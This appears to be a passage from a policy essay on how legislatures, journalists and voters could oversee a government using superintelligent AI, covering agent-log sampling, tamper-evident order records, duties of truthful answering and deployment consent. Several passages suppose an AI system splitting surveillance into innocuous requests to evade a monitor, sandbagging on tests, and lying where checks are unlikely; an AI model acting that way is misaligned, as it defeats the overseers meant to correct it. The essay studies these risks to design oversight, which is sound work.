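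The cause also has support across party lines. *Congress Must Reassert Its Role in Science and Technology Policy* (2021), published in the conservative magazine National Review, argued that Congress had become too deferential to executive agencies partly because it had discarded its own technical knowledge. Conservatives who distrust the bureaucracy have as much reason as anyone to want it checked.

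The remaining worry is capture, where overseers come to share the interests of those they oversee. Fellows with links to the industry, borrowed engineers who will return to it, and commissioners from AI companies could all bring the industry's assumptions with them. Kosar thinks privately funded fellowships do more good than harm, but he asks why Congress relies on them when it could hire people itself. The new bill calls for measures to prevent or reduce conflicts of interest among borrowed experts.

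Having no experts also leaves Congress open to capture, as a group of legislators warned in a letter (Office of Rep. Mark Takano, 2023). According to Moran, six of the largest technology companies employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress, or more than 350 in total.

Governments as well as companies can capture analysts, and capture by the government would be the greater danger if a minister commanded the superintelligence. A joint committee on AI might come to promote the technology it oversees, as the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy did, if its members saw a powerful government system mainly as an advantage over China. Rotating the members and giving the minority some control over the staff would make this less likely, though Luján's and Baird's proposals include neither measure.

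### What has Congress decided since the election?

Congress had settled very little by 1 December 2026. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) notes that Democrats take control of both chambers, and of the power to subpoena, on 3 January 2027. Trump can veto a new law, but Congress can hold hearings, investigate, and create a select committee by resolution without his signature.

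The select committee became an issue in the contest to lead the Senate Democrats. John Hickenlooper of Colorado proposed one to both candidates, Chuck Schumer and Van Hollen, while he was deciding whom to endorse. Van Hollen supported the idea. Two senators who expected to chair important committees were more cautious, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. Ron Wyden wanted to see the details first, and Bernie Sanders didn't immediately endorse it.

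Schumer won on 1 December without taking a position on the committee. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, add that Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming House speaker, declined in October to rule out a special panel on AI. Some incoming committee chairs were lobbying against one to protect their jurisdictions. These chairs will soon have subpoena power, so a new committee would probably need their support or a leader willing to overrule them.

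Members of the House started an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, an informal bipartisan group of more than two dozen members. When an AI system malfunctions or is compromised, the caucus plans to respond quickly by asking members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies what happened. This could get facts to Congress within days. But a caucus can't subpoena anyone, and the contacts may work for the company or agency that caused the incident.

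The bill to revive the technology office will expire with the old Congress on 3 January unless both chambers pass it first. Its supporters have introduced earlier versions since 2019, and none became law. Because the 1972 law still exists, the new majority could restart the office by funding it in an annual spending bill, but the office would then operate without the revival bill's 14-day deadline and other new rules.

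## Would an AI system of the legislature's own solve the problem?

A revived technology office might have 19 analysts, or 300 with much more money. Neither staff could read everything that thousands of AI agents do in a week, so the office would need its own AI systems to do most of the reading.

When a US federal agency makes a major rule, it compiles a record of studies, cost estimates and public comments that few congressional offices have time to read. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* proposes that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the Congressional Research Service and the Congressional Budget Office run AI tools that read these records. Staff could then ask in ordinary language which alternatives the agency considered, how it interpreted the law, or which assumptions its conclusion depended on.

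For example, a housing ministry might claim that a new insulation rule is worth its $1.5 billion cost because it will save households $100 million a year for 30 years. Economists value distant savings less than immediate ones. If the ministry discounts the savings at 2% a year, they are worth about $2.2 billion today and the rule pays for itself. At 7%, they are worth about $1.2 billion, which is less than the rule costs. A tool that pointed this out would let a member with no training in economics ask why the ministry had chosen 2%.

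The article admits that such tools would help only legislators who want to oversee agencies, and that agencies mostly control the records. A tool could find a weak assumption in the ministry's file, but it could not find information the ministry had left out.

### What Congress uses today

In 2024 the Committee on House Administration, which oversees the House's internal operations, argued that AI could help Congress's small staff match the capabilities of the executive branch. It warned that oversight would suffer if Congress fell further behind. Congress has since adopted AI widely, but mostly for office work.

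According to The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026), the House bought 6,000 licences for Microsoft's Copilot in 2025, and offices were using about half of them by August 2026. Staff use chatbots to sort mail, write speeches and draft amendments. One subcommittee had AI suggest witnesses for a hearing and help write the questions, which is closer to oversight. Most staff who spoke to the newspaper didn't know the rules on using AI. One aide had pasted a chatbot's reply into the public summary of an amendment to a defence bill, including the words "Claude responded".

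The Senate is more cautious. NPR's *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (2026) reported that staff had three chat tools, which could not reach internal drives or email by themselves, and no agents. A Senate aide therefore couldn't have an agent read a million pages of an agency's logs on the Senate's drives. Daniel Schuman, who runs a think tank on government institutions, told NPR that leaks were a significant risk, but that the officials who approve software also have an incentive to refuse, because people would blame them if something went wrong.

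Less is known about the use of chatbots in secret work. In March, The Spokesman-Review's *ChatGPT, other chatbots approved for official use in the Senate* reported that a spokesperson for the Senate Intelligence Committee's Democrats had declined, for security reasons, to discuss how the committee used chatbots.

GAO is probably closest to what the article proposes. In its *AI Strategy* (2026), GAO rates its own progress as "foundational" or "developing", the lower two of three levels. Staff must review AI-generated material before using it in an audit, tie it to sources that others can check, and disclose it. The strategy also says that AI cannot replace first-hand evidence, such as what auditors see on a site visit. In March GAO listed five AI tools in regular use, including one that searches audit findings and one that sorts public comments. None of the tools it listed was for examining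 an AI system that an agency runs.

### What would make the system independent?

A legislature's system should come from a different developer than the executive's, or at least be trained separately, because models from the same developer tend to share mistakes. The House doesn't have much variety so far. ChatGPT made up 88% of the AI spending visible in House records, which is the only spending counted in *Congress spends 88% of its AI budget on ChatGPT* (Stan, 2026). If an agency also relied on OpenAI's models, many House offices would be checking the agency with a system closely related to its own.

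The legislature would also need control over what its system may write. The House's Copilot refuses to produce anything that criticises a politician or a party. The rule is sensible for a publicly funded office tool, but an oversight system with the same rule might refuse to write that a minister had misled a committee.

A legislature can also lose access to a system it rents. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees, and *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn 2026) reports that the company therefore switched both models off for everyone that evening. Anthropic restored customers' access to Fable 5 on 1 July, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Officials had told the company they were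 worried about a way around Fable's safeguards. That concern had nothing to do with Congress, but a congressional investigation that relied on Fable would still have lost it for almost three weeks.

A legislature could protect itself by keeping a copy of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and running the model on computers it controls. Anyone can download the weights of some models. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* notes that Switzerland built its GovGPT on one of these models, from Meta. But such models are usually weaker than the best commercial ones. A developer might agree to supply a copy of a stronger model, but it would worry about theft, and the copy would soon be out of date. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* suggests that governments may need to develop AI themselves for their most important functions, which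 would be safer but far more expensive.

The legislature also needs its own people to test the system. O'Keefe proposes a Congressional AI Research Office, under Congress's sole control, because he thinks Congress would be unwise to depend on the executive's testing centre. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* is more open to using the centre, but the events of 2026 favour O'Keefe's view. The White House stopped the centre from publishing, and in June the Supreme Court ended Congress's power to protect the heads of independent agencies from dismissal by the president. The new office would still rely heavily on outside evaluations, including the executive's, so its staff would need enough skill to find the flaws in them. They could test the legislature's system by planting 50 improper searches in an old log and counting how many the system found.

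O'Keefe would give the office separate majority and minority staffs and some shared staff. The majority would get more money, but the minority would have significant protections. Equal access to the AI system itself would be better for oversight, because the majority often belongs to the same party as the president or minister. The minority would also need to keep its questions private, since a list of them would show the minister what the minority suspected.

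Legislators with equal access to an AI system may still get different answers depending on their party. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, tested chatbots with the kind of requests officials might write. One request asked for an evidence-based answer for a politician from a particular German party. Changing the politician's party reversed the model's answer about which policy the evidence most strongly supported. The tests were small and didn't always produce this effect. Still, the office could put every important question to its system twice, with the parties swapped, and investigate any difference.

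If a system met all these conditions, the committee would still depend on an AI, but one that didn't answer to the minister. That is a real improvement when the two systems are similarly capable. If the minister's system is much stronger and has orders to hide what it does, it could split the surveillance into thousands of harmless-looking requests about drivers, donors and restaurant bookings. Parliament's model might read every request without detecting the connection between them.

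### What would the reading cost?

The team that investigated the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of computing credits to study an episode involving about 1,200 agents. Suppose, for illustration, that reading one week's work by that many agents costs the same. Reading the work of 30,000 agents, the number Anthropic has reported running at once, would then cost 25 times as much, or $10 million a week. The American testing centre gets that much for a whole year. A year of such reading would cost $520 million, nearly two-thirds of GAO's entire appropriation of roughly $812 million.

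The office could read a random sample of the agents instead:

| Share of agents read each week | Weekly cost | Chance of catching one agent's single improper act | Chance of catching an act that 100 different agents each commit once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | $10 million | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | $1 million | 10% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | $100,000 | 1% | 63% |
| 0.1% | $10,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

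The 63% comes from 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, because each of the 100 agents has a 99% chance of being left out of the sample. If one agent committed all 100 acts, a 1% sample would catch it only 1% of the time. If that agent continued for 13 weeks and the office drew a new sample each week, the chance would reach about 12%. The table's figures also depend on the office's system recognising every improper act it reads. If it missed three in ten, the 63% would fall to about 50%.

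*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* argues that AI can make complex government accountable only if oversight costs like these grow more slowly than the complexity of what is being overseen, and accepts that its proposal fails otherwise.

Sampling meets that condition for common faults, as with the visits to insulated homes, because the sample doesn't have to grow with the number of agents. For rare abuses, it does. The 1% sample in the table means reading the work of 300 agents. If the government ran 3 million agents instead of 30,000, and 100 of them were spying on the opposition, a sample of 300 would have about a 1% chance of including one. To get back to 63%, the office would have to read the work of 30,000 agents, 100 times as many.

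Reading will probably get cheaper, but governments will probably also run more agents. The office could spend less by having a cheap model read everything and pass suspicious cases to a better one, but it would then miss any problem the cheap model failed to flag.

### A record of the minister's orders

The office would have far less to read if it looked at the orders people gave the system. If the minister and 20 officials each gave 50 orders a day, two or three staff could read all of them at a minute each. They wouldn't need an AI system, so it wouldn't matter that the minister had a better one.

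The minister must not be able to alter the record afterwards, and a standard cryptographic method can reveal any change. A computer turns each order into a short code called a hash. Changing one word of the order produces a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to write another text with the same one. Each entry also includes the previous entry's hash, so changing an old order would change every hash after it. Every evening the ministry sends the latest hash to parliament's clerk, a court and the opposition. They can't work out the orders from it, but if they obtain the record later, they can recalculate the hashes and compare them with the ones they received.

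In the surveillance example, the minister might have ordered the system on 3 March to find out what the twelve politicians were planning. In June the committee demands her orders, and she deletes that one before handing over the rest. The hashes from 3 March onwards no longer match those the clerk received. The committee doesn't know what the order was, but it knows that someone tampered with the record for that day and can question her about it.

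The method also makes secrecy less harmful. A minister with a good reason to withhold an order could do so for years, but she couldn't rewrite it in the meantime. But if she never opened the record, the committee would know only that a file it couldn't read hadn't changed. Somebody else, such as a judge or a small committee with security clearances, would need the power to overrule her.

Hashes can't reveal an order that never entered the record. The minister might use a second terminal or a private chatbot, and it is hard even to decide which conversations count as official. When AlgorithmWatch asked Germany's digital ministry for Karsten Wildberger's chatbot prompts, the ministry replied that he hadn't used AI chatbots in his role as minister, although he had told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he often used one for an hour or two a day to structure his thoughts. In Britain, a magazine obtained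 seven of a minister's ChatGPT prompts, but the government rejected wider requests as "vexatious". A law on recording orders should therefore cover any AI system a minister uses for public business, whatever capacity she claims to be acting in. An independent body could also run the recorder and inspect the system for other ways to give it orders.

Vague orders are another weakness, because an order such as "protect the election" would look harmless in any record. The record would be more useful if it included the system's standing instructions. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* proposes that agencies keep a dossier on each AI system that influences their decisions, with a log of changes and the names of those who can authorise them. If the minister gave no new order in March, but one of her officials changed the definition of "foreign interference" to include any politician who meets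 a foreign diplomat, the log would show the new definition and the committee would know whom to call.

### A duty to answer truthfully

Parliament could also require the executive's system to answer an authorised committee truthfully. If that duty rested only on an order from the minister, she could secretly withdraw the order. A duty that the developer built in before delivery, in a way she couldn't undo, would be safer. The system would then still obey the minister about what to do, but parliament would decide what it had to disclose.

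The committee could ask whether the system had collected or inferred anything about the plans of any member of parliament since January. An honest system would answer yes, name the twelve politicians, and point to the orders and the briefings that used the results. In an afternoon, the committee would learn the kind of thing that Senate staff spent years finding in the CIA's files.

But if the committee asked only whether the system had "watched" anyone, it might get a "no" that was true but useless. The duty should therefore require the system to correct a misleading question and to volunteer facts the committee would obviously want. Ministers would object that they couldn't ask for frank advice if parliament might hear all of it. Parliament could meet much of this objection by asking only about orders and actions. If the minister alone decided which answers were too secret to give, she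 could hide the surveillance, so here too a judge might have to decide.

Parliament would still need to know that nobody had tampered with the duty. To check, the committee could mix in questions it already knew the answers to. If it asked 200 questions, knew the answers to 20, and the system lied in reply to 20 of the 200 at random, the chance of at least one lie falling on a question the committee could check would be almost 90%. But a system under orders to lie would lie about whatever the committee was least likely to know, and a superintelligence would be very good at guessing what that was. Catching a lie would prove that something was wrong, but catching none would be much weaker evidence of honesty than the 90% suggests.

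### Consent before deployment

O'Keefe would involve the legislature before the executive uses an AI system. Congress would ban the executive from using AI for certain dangerous purposes, perhaps including criminal investigations, prosecutions and domestic intelligence, unless Congress had approved the particular system. To get approval, the executive would have to submit a description of the system, its test results, its safeguards, who could use it and for what, and which later changes the executive wanted permission to make. Congress would negotiate over the proposal and then vote on it as an ordinary law. Officials who knowingly used an unapproved system would face civil and criminal penalties, as would suppliers who knowingly helped them.

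O'Keefe compares this to Senate hearings on the president's nominees for high office. Congress can't write rules in advance for every choice that goes into an AI system, but it can more easily judge a particular system, as senators judge a nominee.

The legislature also has leverage before it grants approval, because the executive needs its vote. If the interior minister applied to use her system against foreign interference, the committee could refuse until she explained how it would treat information about politicians. As conditions of approval, it could require a ban on collecting or inferring anything about legislators and their staff, a tamper-evident record of orders, and a built-in duty to answer. She could still break these conditions later, but she could not claim that she didn't know them.

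O'Keefe suggests that Congress could let risky approvals expire after a set period, or make them void if the executive breaks a condition. Expiry could be very powerful in the American system. If an approval were permanent, the president could veto a law withdrawing it, and Congress would need two-thirds of each chamber to override the veto. If it lasted only a year, either chamber could end it by declining to renew it.

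O'Keefe takes seriously the objection that a gridlocked Congress would judge complicated systems badly and hold back useful ones, but he answers that automating the executive without much stronger oversight would be worse. The law creating the ban would itself need the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber. In a parliamentary system, the minister's own majority would usually decide whether to approve her AI system, so consent might be a formality unless the opposition also had a say.

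Officials could also get around the ban. O'Keefe would let agencies develop and test systems without prior approval, because otherwise they would have nothing to show Congress. A minister could then call three months of surveillance a trial. O'Keefe thinks careful drafting can prevent this, but a court would first have to learn what the trial involved.

Tests may not show what the system will do later. If the minister ordered an obedient superintelligence to hide its ability to track politicians, it would do badly on purpose when parliament's testers asked it to try. A weaker model helping the testers might not notice. The committee could still refuse to approve any system its testers couldn't assess, although that would be hard to defend if a rival country were already using something similar.

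## Can voters and journalists judge a government whose work they cannot follow?

Unlike a parliamentary committee, voters and journalists can't summon a minister or hire analysts, and most voters will spend very little time on the matter. They mostly have to decide whom to believe.

### Choosing between two experts

Suppose the housing ministry announces that a new wall insulation designed by its superintelligence is safe, but an independent engineer warns that it traps damp and will fill homes with mould. A tenant who knows nothing about walls has to decide whom to believe. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks whether a novice like her can have good reasons for trusting one expert over another without becoming an expert herself. He thinks she sometimes can, and discusses five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, interests and track records.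 All of them become harder to use if everyone the tenant might consult relies on the same superintelligence.

She can't check most of the arguments about vapour and heat, but Goldman suggests she can still watch how the dispute goes. If the engineer answers every point the ministry makes and the ministry answers none of the engineer's, the engineer probably knows more. He warns that quick, smooth replies are a poor sign of knowledge, because a well-coached witness can give them too. A superintelligence could supply such replies even to the side that is wrong.

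The tenant might instead count how many experts agree. Goldman uses probability theory to show that this can be worthless. Suppose the superintelligence gets such questions right nine times in ten, and nobody has ordered it to lie. It is then nine times as likely to call the insulation safe if it is safe as if it isn't, so a tenant who began with no idea should become 90% confident. A newspaper then reports that the insulation is safe. To find out how much this adds, she should multiply the nine by

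chance that the paper agrees when the system is right / chance that it agrees when the system is wrong.

| What the newspaper does | Agrees when the system is right | Agrees when the system is wrong | Tenant's confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prints the system's answer | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Prints it four times in five, without checking | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| Sends a reporter to look for damp | 95% | 50% | 94% |
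| Reaches its own, equally reliable view | 90% | 10% | 99% |

Goldman calls a source like the first two a non-discriminating reflector. His example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so a thousand of them are no better evidence than the guru alone. Ten newspapers that just print the system's answer would leave the tenant's confidence at 90%. A newspaper that starts from the system's answer can still be useful, as long as it has some chance of noticing when that answer is wrong.

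Credentials have the same weakness. Goldman treats them as a form of agreement in which established experts vouch for new ones. If a professional body used the superintelligence to write its standards and mark its exams, its certificates would reflect the system's mistakes.

Interests are often easier for the public to discover. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-funded studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. The tenant could find out who pays the engineer. But an engineer with no stake in the outcome might have done her calculations on a system that the minister controls, and the tenant would then be relying on the minister without knowing it. The philosopher Alexander Guerrero asks whether novices are in a hopeless position when every available expert may be biased, and suggests that this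 is often the position they are in.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. Only an astronomer can predict an eclipse a century ahead, but when the day comes anyone can see whether the prediction was right. A superintelligence could soon build up a superb record of this kind, but only on questions where the minister had no reason to order a lie. After 1,000 correct flood forecasts, voters should trust the next forecast, but they would have hardly any more reason to believe the system's denial that it had watched opposition politicians. They also might never see an outcome to check that denial against.

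### What an independent press adds

In *Press Coverage and Political Accountability*, Snyder and Strömberg (2008) measured how much local newspapers affect members of the US House of Representatives. Comparing members who get a lot of coverage with those who get little would be misleading, because people who care about politics may both read more news and watch their politicians more closely. Snyder and Strömberg therefore used the mismatch between newspaper markets, which form around cities, and congressional districts, whose boundaries follow other rules. A paper has more reason to cover a politician who represents most of its readers. In one Missouri district, 93% of the readers of a St Joseph newspaper lived inside the district, but only 18% of *The Kansas City Star*'s readers did.

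They gave each area a score from 0 to 1 by averaging these shares, with more weight for papers that sold more copies there. If a paper with 80% of its readers in the district has three-quarters of local sales, and a paper with 20% has the rest, the score is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65. They then counted articles in 161 newspapers and compared the scores with two decades of surveys, congressional records and spending data. They estimated that a move from the lowest possible score to the highest would have these effects:

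| Outcome | Estimated change |
| --- | --- |
| Articles about the member in a typical paper, which prints about 100 a year | About 50 more a year |
| Voters who can name a House candidate (31% on average) | About 28 percentage points more |
| The member's appearances as a witness at congressional hearings, often to seek money for the district | 46% more |
| Gap between Republican and Democratic voting records | 25% smaller |
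| Federal spending per person | 10% higher |

Real districts typically differ by only about a quarter of this range, so the usual effects are about a quarter as large. The spending result is also less secure than the others. It fell to between 3% and 5% when Snyder and Strömberg looked only at places whose score changed because officials had redrawn the boundaries. Winning more federal money for one district also isn't the same as governing well.

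The results for voters are more convincing, because people in high-scoring areas knew more about the one politician their newspaper covered but were no better at naming their senators or saying which party controlled the House. Coverage could also lose that politician an election. Jack Brooks of Texas, whose district had a high score, testified at 14 hearings in 1994, and at one he asked for money for local public works. The *Houston Chronicle* reported that year that he had supported a crime bill banning assault weapons, which was unpopular in his district, and he lost the election.

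Myers (2025), in *Press Coverage and Accountability in State Legislatures*, applied the same method to state politicians, whom far fewer people follow. Only 10% of voters in his survey could name their state legislator. A fairly typical increase in the score raised that share by about three percentage points. Where coverage was greater, legislators also sponsored more bills and missed fewer votes, and moderate candidates had a larger advantage over extreme ones.

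Both studies are about politicians whose votes and bills are public, so a reporter with enough time could find out what they had done. They don't show what the press can achieve when the facts are secret. They also count articles regardless of where the information came from. A newspaper that printed many articles repeating a superintelligence's account of the minister's work would score well on such a count while adding nothing to what the ministry said. A reporter can investigate the housing case by knocking on doors and looking for damp, but in the surveillance case she would need someone who knew about it to talk to her.

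### Can voters go by results?

Voters might be able to judge a government by its results without following its work at all. A voter can check whether her home is warmer and her pay has risen, and vote the government out if she isn't satisfied. Political scientists call this retrospective voting. It requires little of voters, and it gives politicians a reason to use whatever knowledge they have to produce good results.

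How much a voter can learn from results depends on how much they vary with the quality of the government. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a good government has a 70% chance of a prosperous term and a bad one has a 40% chance. A voter who started with no opinion should be about 64% confident that the government is good after a prosperous term (0.7 / 1.1), and 33% confident after a poor one. Now give both governments a superintelligence that runs the economy well whoever is in charge, so that their chances rise to 95% and 90%. After a prosperous term, she should be only 51% confident. A poor term should still lower her confidence to 33%, but fewer than one term in ten would be poor. People would be better off, but they would learn very little from results about whether to keep the government.

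Voters may also blame a government for things it didn't cause. In July 1916 sharks killed four people in New Jersey, and the state's beach resorts lost much of their summer trade. In *Democracy for Realists* (2016), Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels estimated that President Woodrow Wilson did about three percentage points worse in the beach counties that November than they would have expected from the rest of the state. No president could have stopped the sharks, so Achen and Bartels concluded that voters punish incumbents for hard times whether or not the incumbents are responsible.

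Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall re-examined this claim in 2018, using every fatal shark attack in American history and county results from presidential elections between 1872 and 2012. They found little evidence that attacks hurt the president's party. The New Jersey result became smaller and less certain when they analysed the data in other reasonable ways, and similar apparent effects often appeared in elections without any shark attacks. Achen and Bartels stood by their finding and objected that most other attacks had not done comparable damage to a local economy.

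Fowler and Hall seem to have the better argument about shark attacks, because one state in one election is weak evidence. But even if voters didn't blame the president for the attacks, they could still misjudge who was responsible for a rise in their pay. Achen and Bartels also argued that voters give far more weight to income growth shortly before an election than to growth earlier in the term. A government with a superintelligence could exploit this habit by timing tax cuts and repairs more precisely than governments do now.

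Voting by results also doesn't protect against secret surveillance of the opposition, because the surveillance wouldn't worsen the results voters notice, such as how warm their homes are. If the surveillance made the government look well prepared, voters might even reward the government for competence.

### Would a personal AI assistant help?

Fowler's co-author Andrew Hall has since proposed, in *Building Political Superintelligence*, giving every citizen an AI system to monitor government. He starts from the newspaper study and suggests that AI could multiply the benefits of better-informed voters. He imagines an assistant that would attend every council and school board meeting, point out decisions that affect its user, file comments on proposed rules, and track what her representatives do between elections. It might also suggest how she should vote.

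People's AI assistants would help most where the facts are public but nobody has time to read them, as with politicians whom no local newspaper covers closely. They could also gather new evidence. If 5,000 households let their assistants pool readings from their heating meters, the assistants could find that homes the ministry had listed as insulated were using as much energy as before. Because the evidence would come from the homes rather than the ministry, people could raise the alarm independently about losses too small for any one household to notice. The assistants would be much less useful against secret surveillance, because their users have no comparable way to measure it.

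Hall lists several problems himself. In Japan, his group found that AI models recommended the Communist Party to left-wing voters, apparently because the models could access the party's website but very little from established newspapers. In another experiment, AI recommendations on shareholder votes matched those of professional advisers quite well, but small changes in a proposal's wording could reverse them. AI agents' stated values also changed as they worked.

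Ownership is the most important problem here. Hall points out that AI companies own and control the agents people use, and asks what would happen if someone told an agent to file a complaint against the company that built it. He wants agents to owe their users a duty like a trustee's, with technical safeguards that would expose any breach. In the surveillance example, the government could be a greater worry than the company. If it ordered the main supplier to make its assistants play down questions about the interior ministry, millions of people could ask separately and get the same reassurance. By Goldman's reasoning, those matching answers would be no better evidence than a single one. Having assistants from several suppliers would make such manipulation harder, as would having assistants show users the original documents.

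Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, would keep language models out of formal democratic decisions, such as combining people's views into a policy or voting in their place. People who lose a majority vote can see how they lost, which gives them a reason to accept the result. If a model produced the decision, they couldn't check how it had weighed their views or rule out tampering. This objection would apply even if the model's judgement were excellent.

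Lazar and Manuali are more hopeful about the informal side of politics, where people look for information, argue and form opinions. Models could find documents, translate or simplify them, and reorder social media feeds to reward extremism less. But they thought the models of the time weren't yet trustworthy enough even for this. When researchers had models summarise public comments to a US agency, the summaries often changed the meaning in subtle but significant ways. Models also tended to report common points and miss unusual ones. Newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes, but it is still worth testing whether they miss unusual points, because the most important document in a pile may be the only one that mentions the surveillance.

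Lazar and Manuali also welcome early evidence that conversations with a model can weaken people's belief in conspiracy theories. The same effect could do harm in the surveillance example, where the claim that the government is secretly watching the opposition would sound like a conspiracy theory but be true. An assistant that was good at talking people out of false suspicions might well talk them out of this true one too. An assistant that helps voters find and compare evidence would be safer than one that tells them what to conclude.

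### Are good results enough?

Suppose a government with a superintelligence is in power for ten years. Homes are warmer, people live longer, taxes are lower, and independent statisticians confirm all of it. But nobody outside the government can follow how it reaches its decisions. Philosophers disagree about whether citizens would still have grounds for complaint.

Joseph Raz's account of authority is the most favourable to such a government. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argued that an authority is normally legitimate if people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by relying on their own judgment. The tenant already has a reason to keep her children from breathing mould. If following the ministry's ventilation rules protects them better than her own guesses would, the rules can have authority over her even though she can't follow the calculations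 behind them.

Raz argued that how far a government's authority reaches depends on the person and the subject. An expert on medicines might not have to defer to the government about their safety, though most people should. He also thought some choices are better left to people themselves, even if they choose badly. In a 2006 essay he added that people must be able to know that an authority is legitimate, since otherwise they could follow the right one only by luck.

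That last condition is hard to meet here. Families can see whether their walls are mouldy, so a government could earn authority over ventilation by its results. Its record on damp is no evidence of whether it can be trusted with opposition politicians' messages. Another of Raz's examples shows why visible mistakes aren't a good guide to serious ones. In a long addition, an error of several thousand may stay hidden until someone redoes the whole sum, even though a tiny one may be obvious at a glance.

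Robert Dahl argued in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989) against what he called guardianship, the idea, at least as old as Plato, that people with superior knowledge and virtue should rule. Its defenders point out that people defer to their doctors. Dahl answered that a patient can refuse the treatment or find another doctor, whereas people under guardians have given up the final say. He also argued that expertise cannot settle political questions, because they involve trade-offs between things people value differently. A superintelligence might calculate that stricter insulation rules would save 300 lives a year and raise rents by 4%. Tenants and landlords could accept both figures and still disagree about what to do.

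A defender of guardianship could reply that a superintelligence would also be better than an election at predicting what people would choose after careful thought. Lazar and Manuali's objection to AI representatives applies here. Predictions based on people's existing opinions treat those opinions as fixed, but people sometimes change their minds by arguing with someone who disagrees, and they value having done so. Predicting people's choices also doesn't give them the power to reject the prediction.

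Voters can remove the minister, so she isn't a guardian in Dahl's sense, but she comes close to being one if they can't find out what she does with the system. Dahl held that citizens need adequate and equal opportunities to learn which choice would serve their interests, as well as final control over which questions the government decides. He complained in a 1985 book that decisions about nuclear weapons had escaped democratic control. To narrow the gap between citizens and experts, he proposed that about a thousand randomly chosen people spend perhaps a year studying an issue with expert help and then publish their conclusions. Such a group could decide how many lives would justify a rise in rents, though it would need some figures from outside the minister's system.

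Philip Pettit argues in *On the People's Terms* (2012) that a slave whose kind master never interferes with him is still not free, because the master could interfere at any time. By the same reasoning, ten good years wouldn't satisfy Pettit if the government could turn its system on anyone without facing a check. He wants citizens to share control over the government, partly by being able to contest what it does. If the system refused a tenant an insulation grant, the tenant would need to learn the reason and be able to challenge the refusal before someone with the power to change it. The twelve politicians can't challenge surveillance they don't know about, so somebody independent would have to be able to discover it and act for them.

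Someone who shares Raz's view could object that rights to challenge decisions can do harm. If appeals delayed the ventilation rules for three years, more children would breathe mould, and equal power over a harmful decision would do little to make up for that. Raz valued democracy largely for producing sound decisions. Dahl could answer that somebody has to decide what counts as sound, and that an official who decides this for everyone has already made the political choice.

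Dahl and Pettit would also disagree with each other. Dahl was wary of letting unelected judges, whom he called quasi-guardians, make the final decision on policy, so he might distrust a tribunal that could overrule elected ministers. Pettit could reply that an election every few years gives the tenant no way to challenge a decision about her own flat, and that a majority might not care what happened to twelve politicians it had voted against.

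Judging by results therefore seems good enough for matters such as damp and flooding, where people can see the outcome, mostly agree on what a good one looks like, and can change course if it goes wrong. It isn't good enough for the government's treatment of its opponents. Even Raz's view wouldn't support it there, because voters couldn't know whether the government deserved their trust. The surveillance might also help the government win the election in which voters were meant to judge it.
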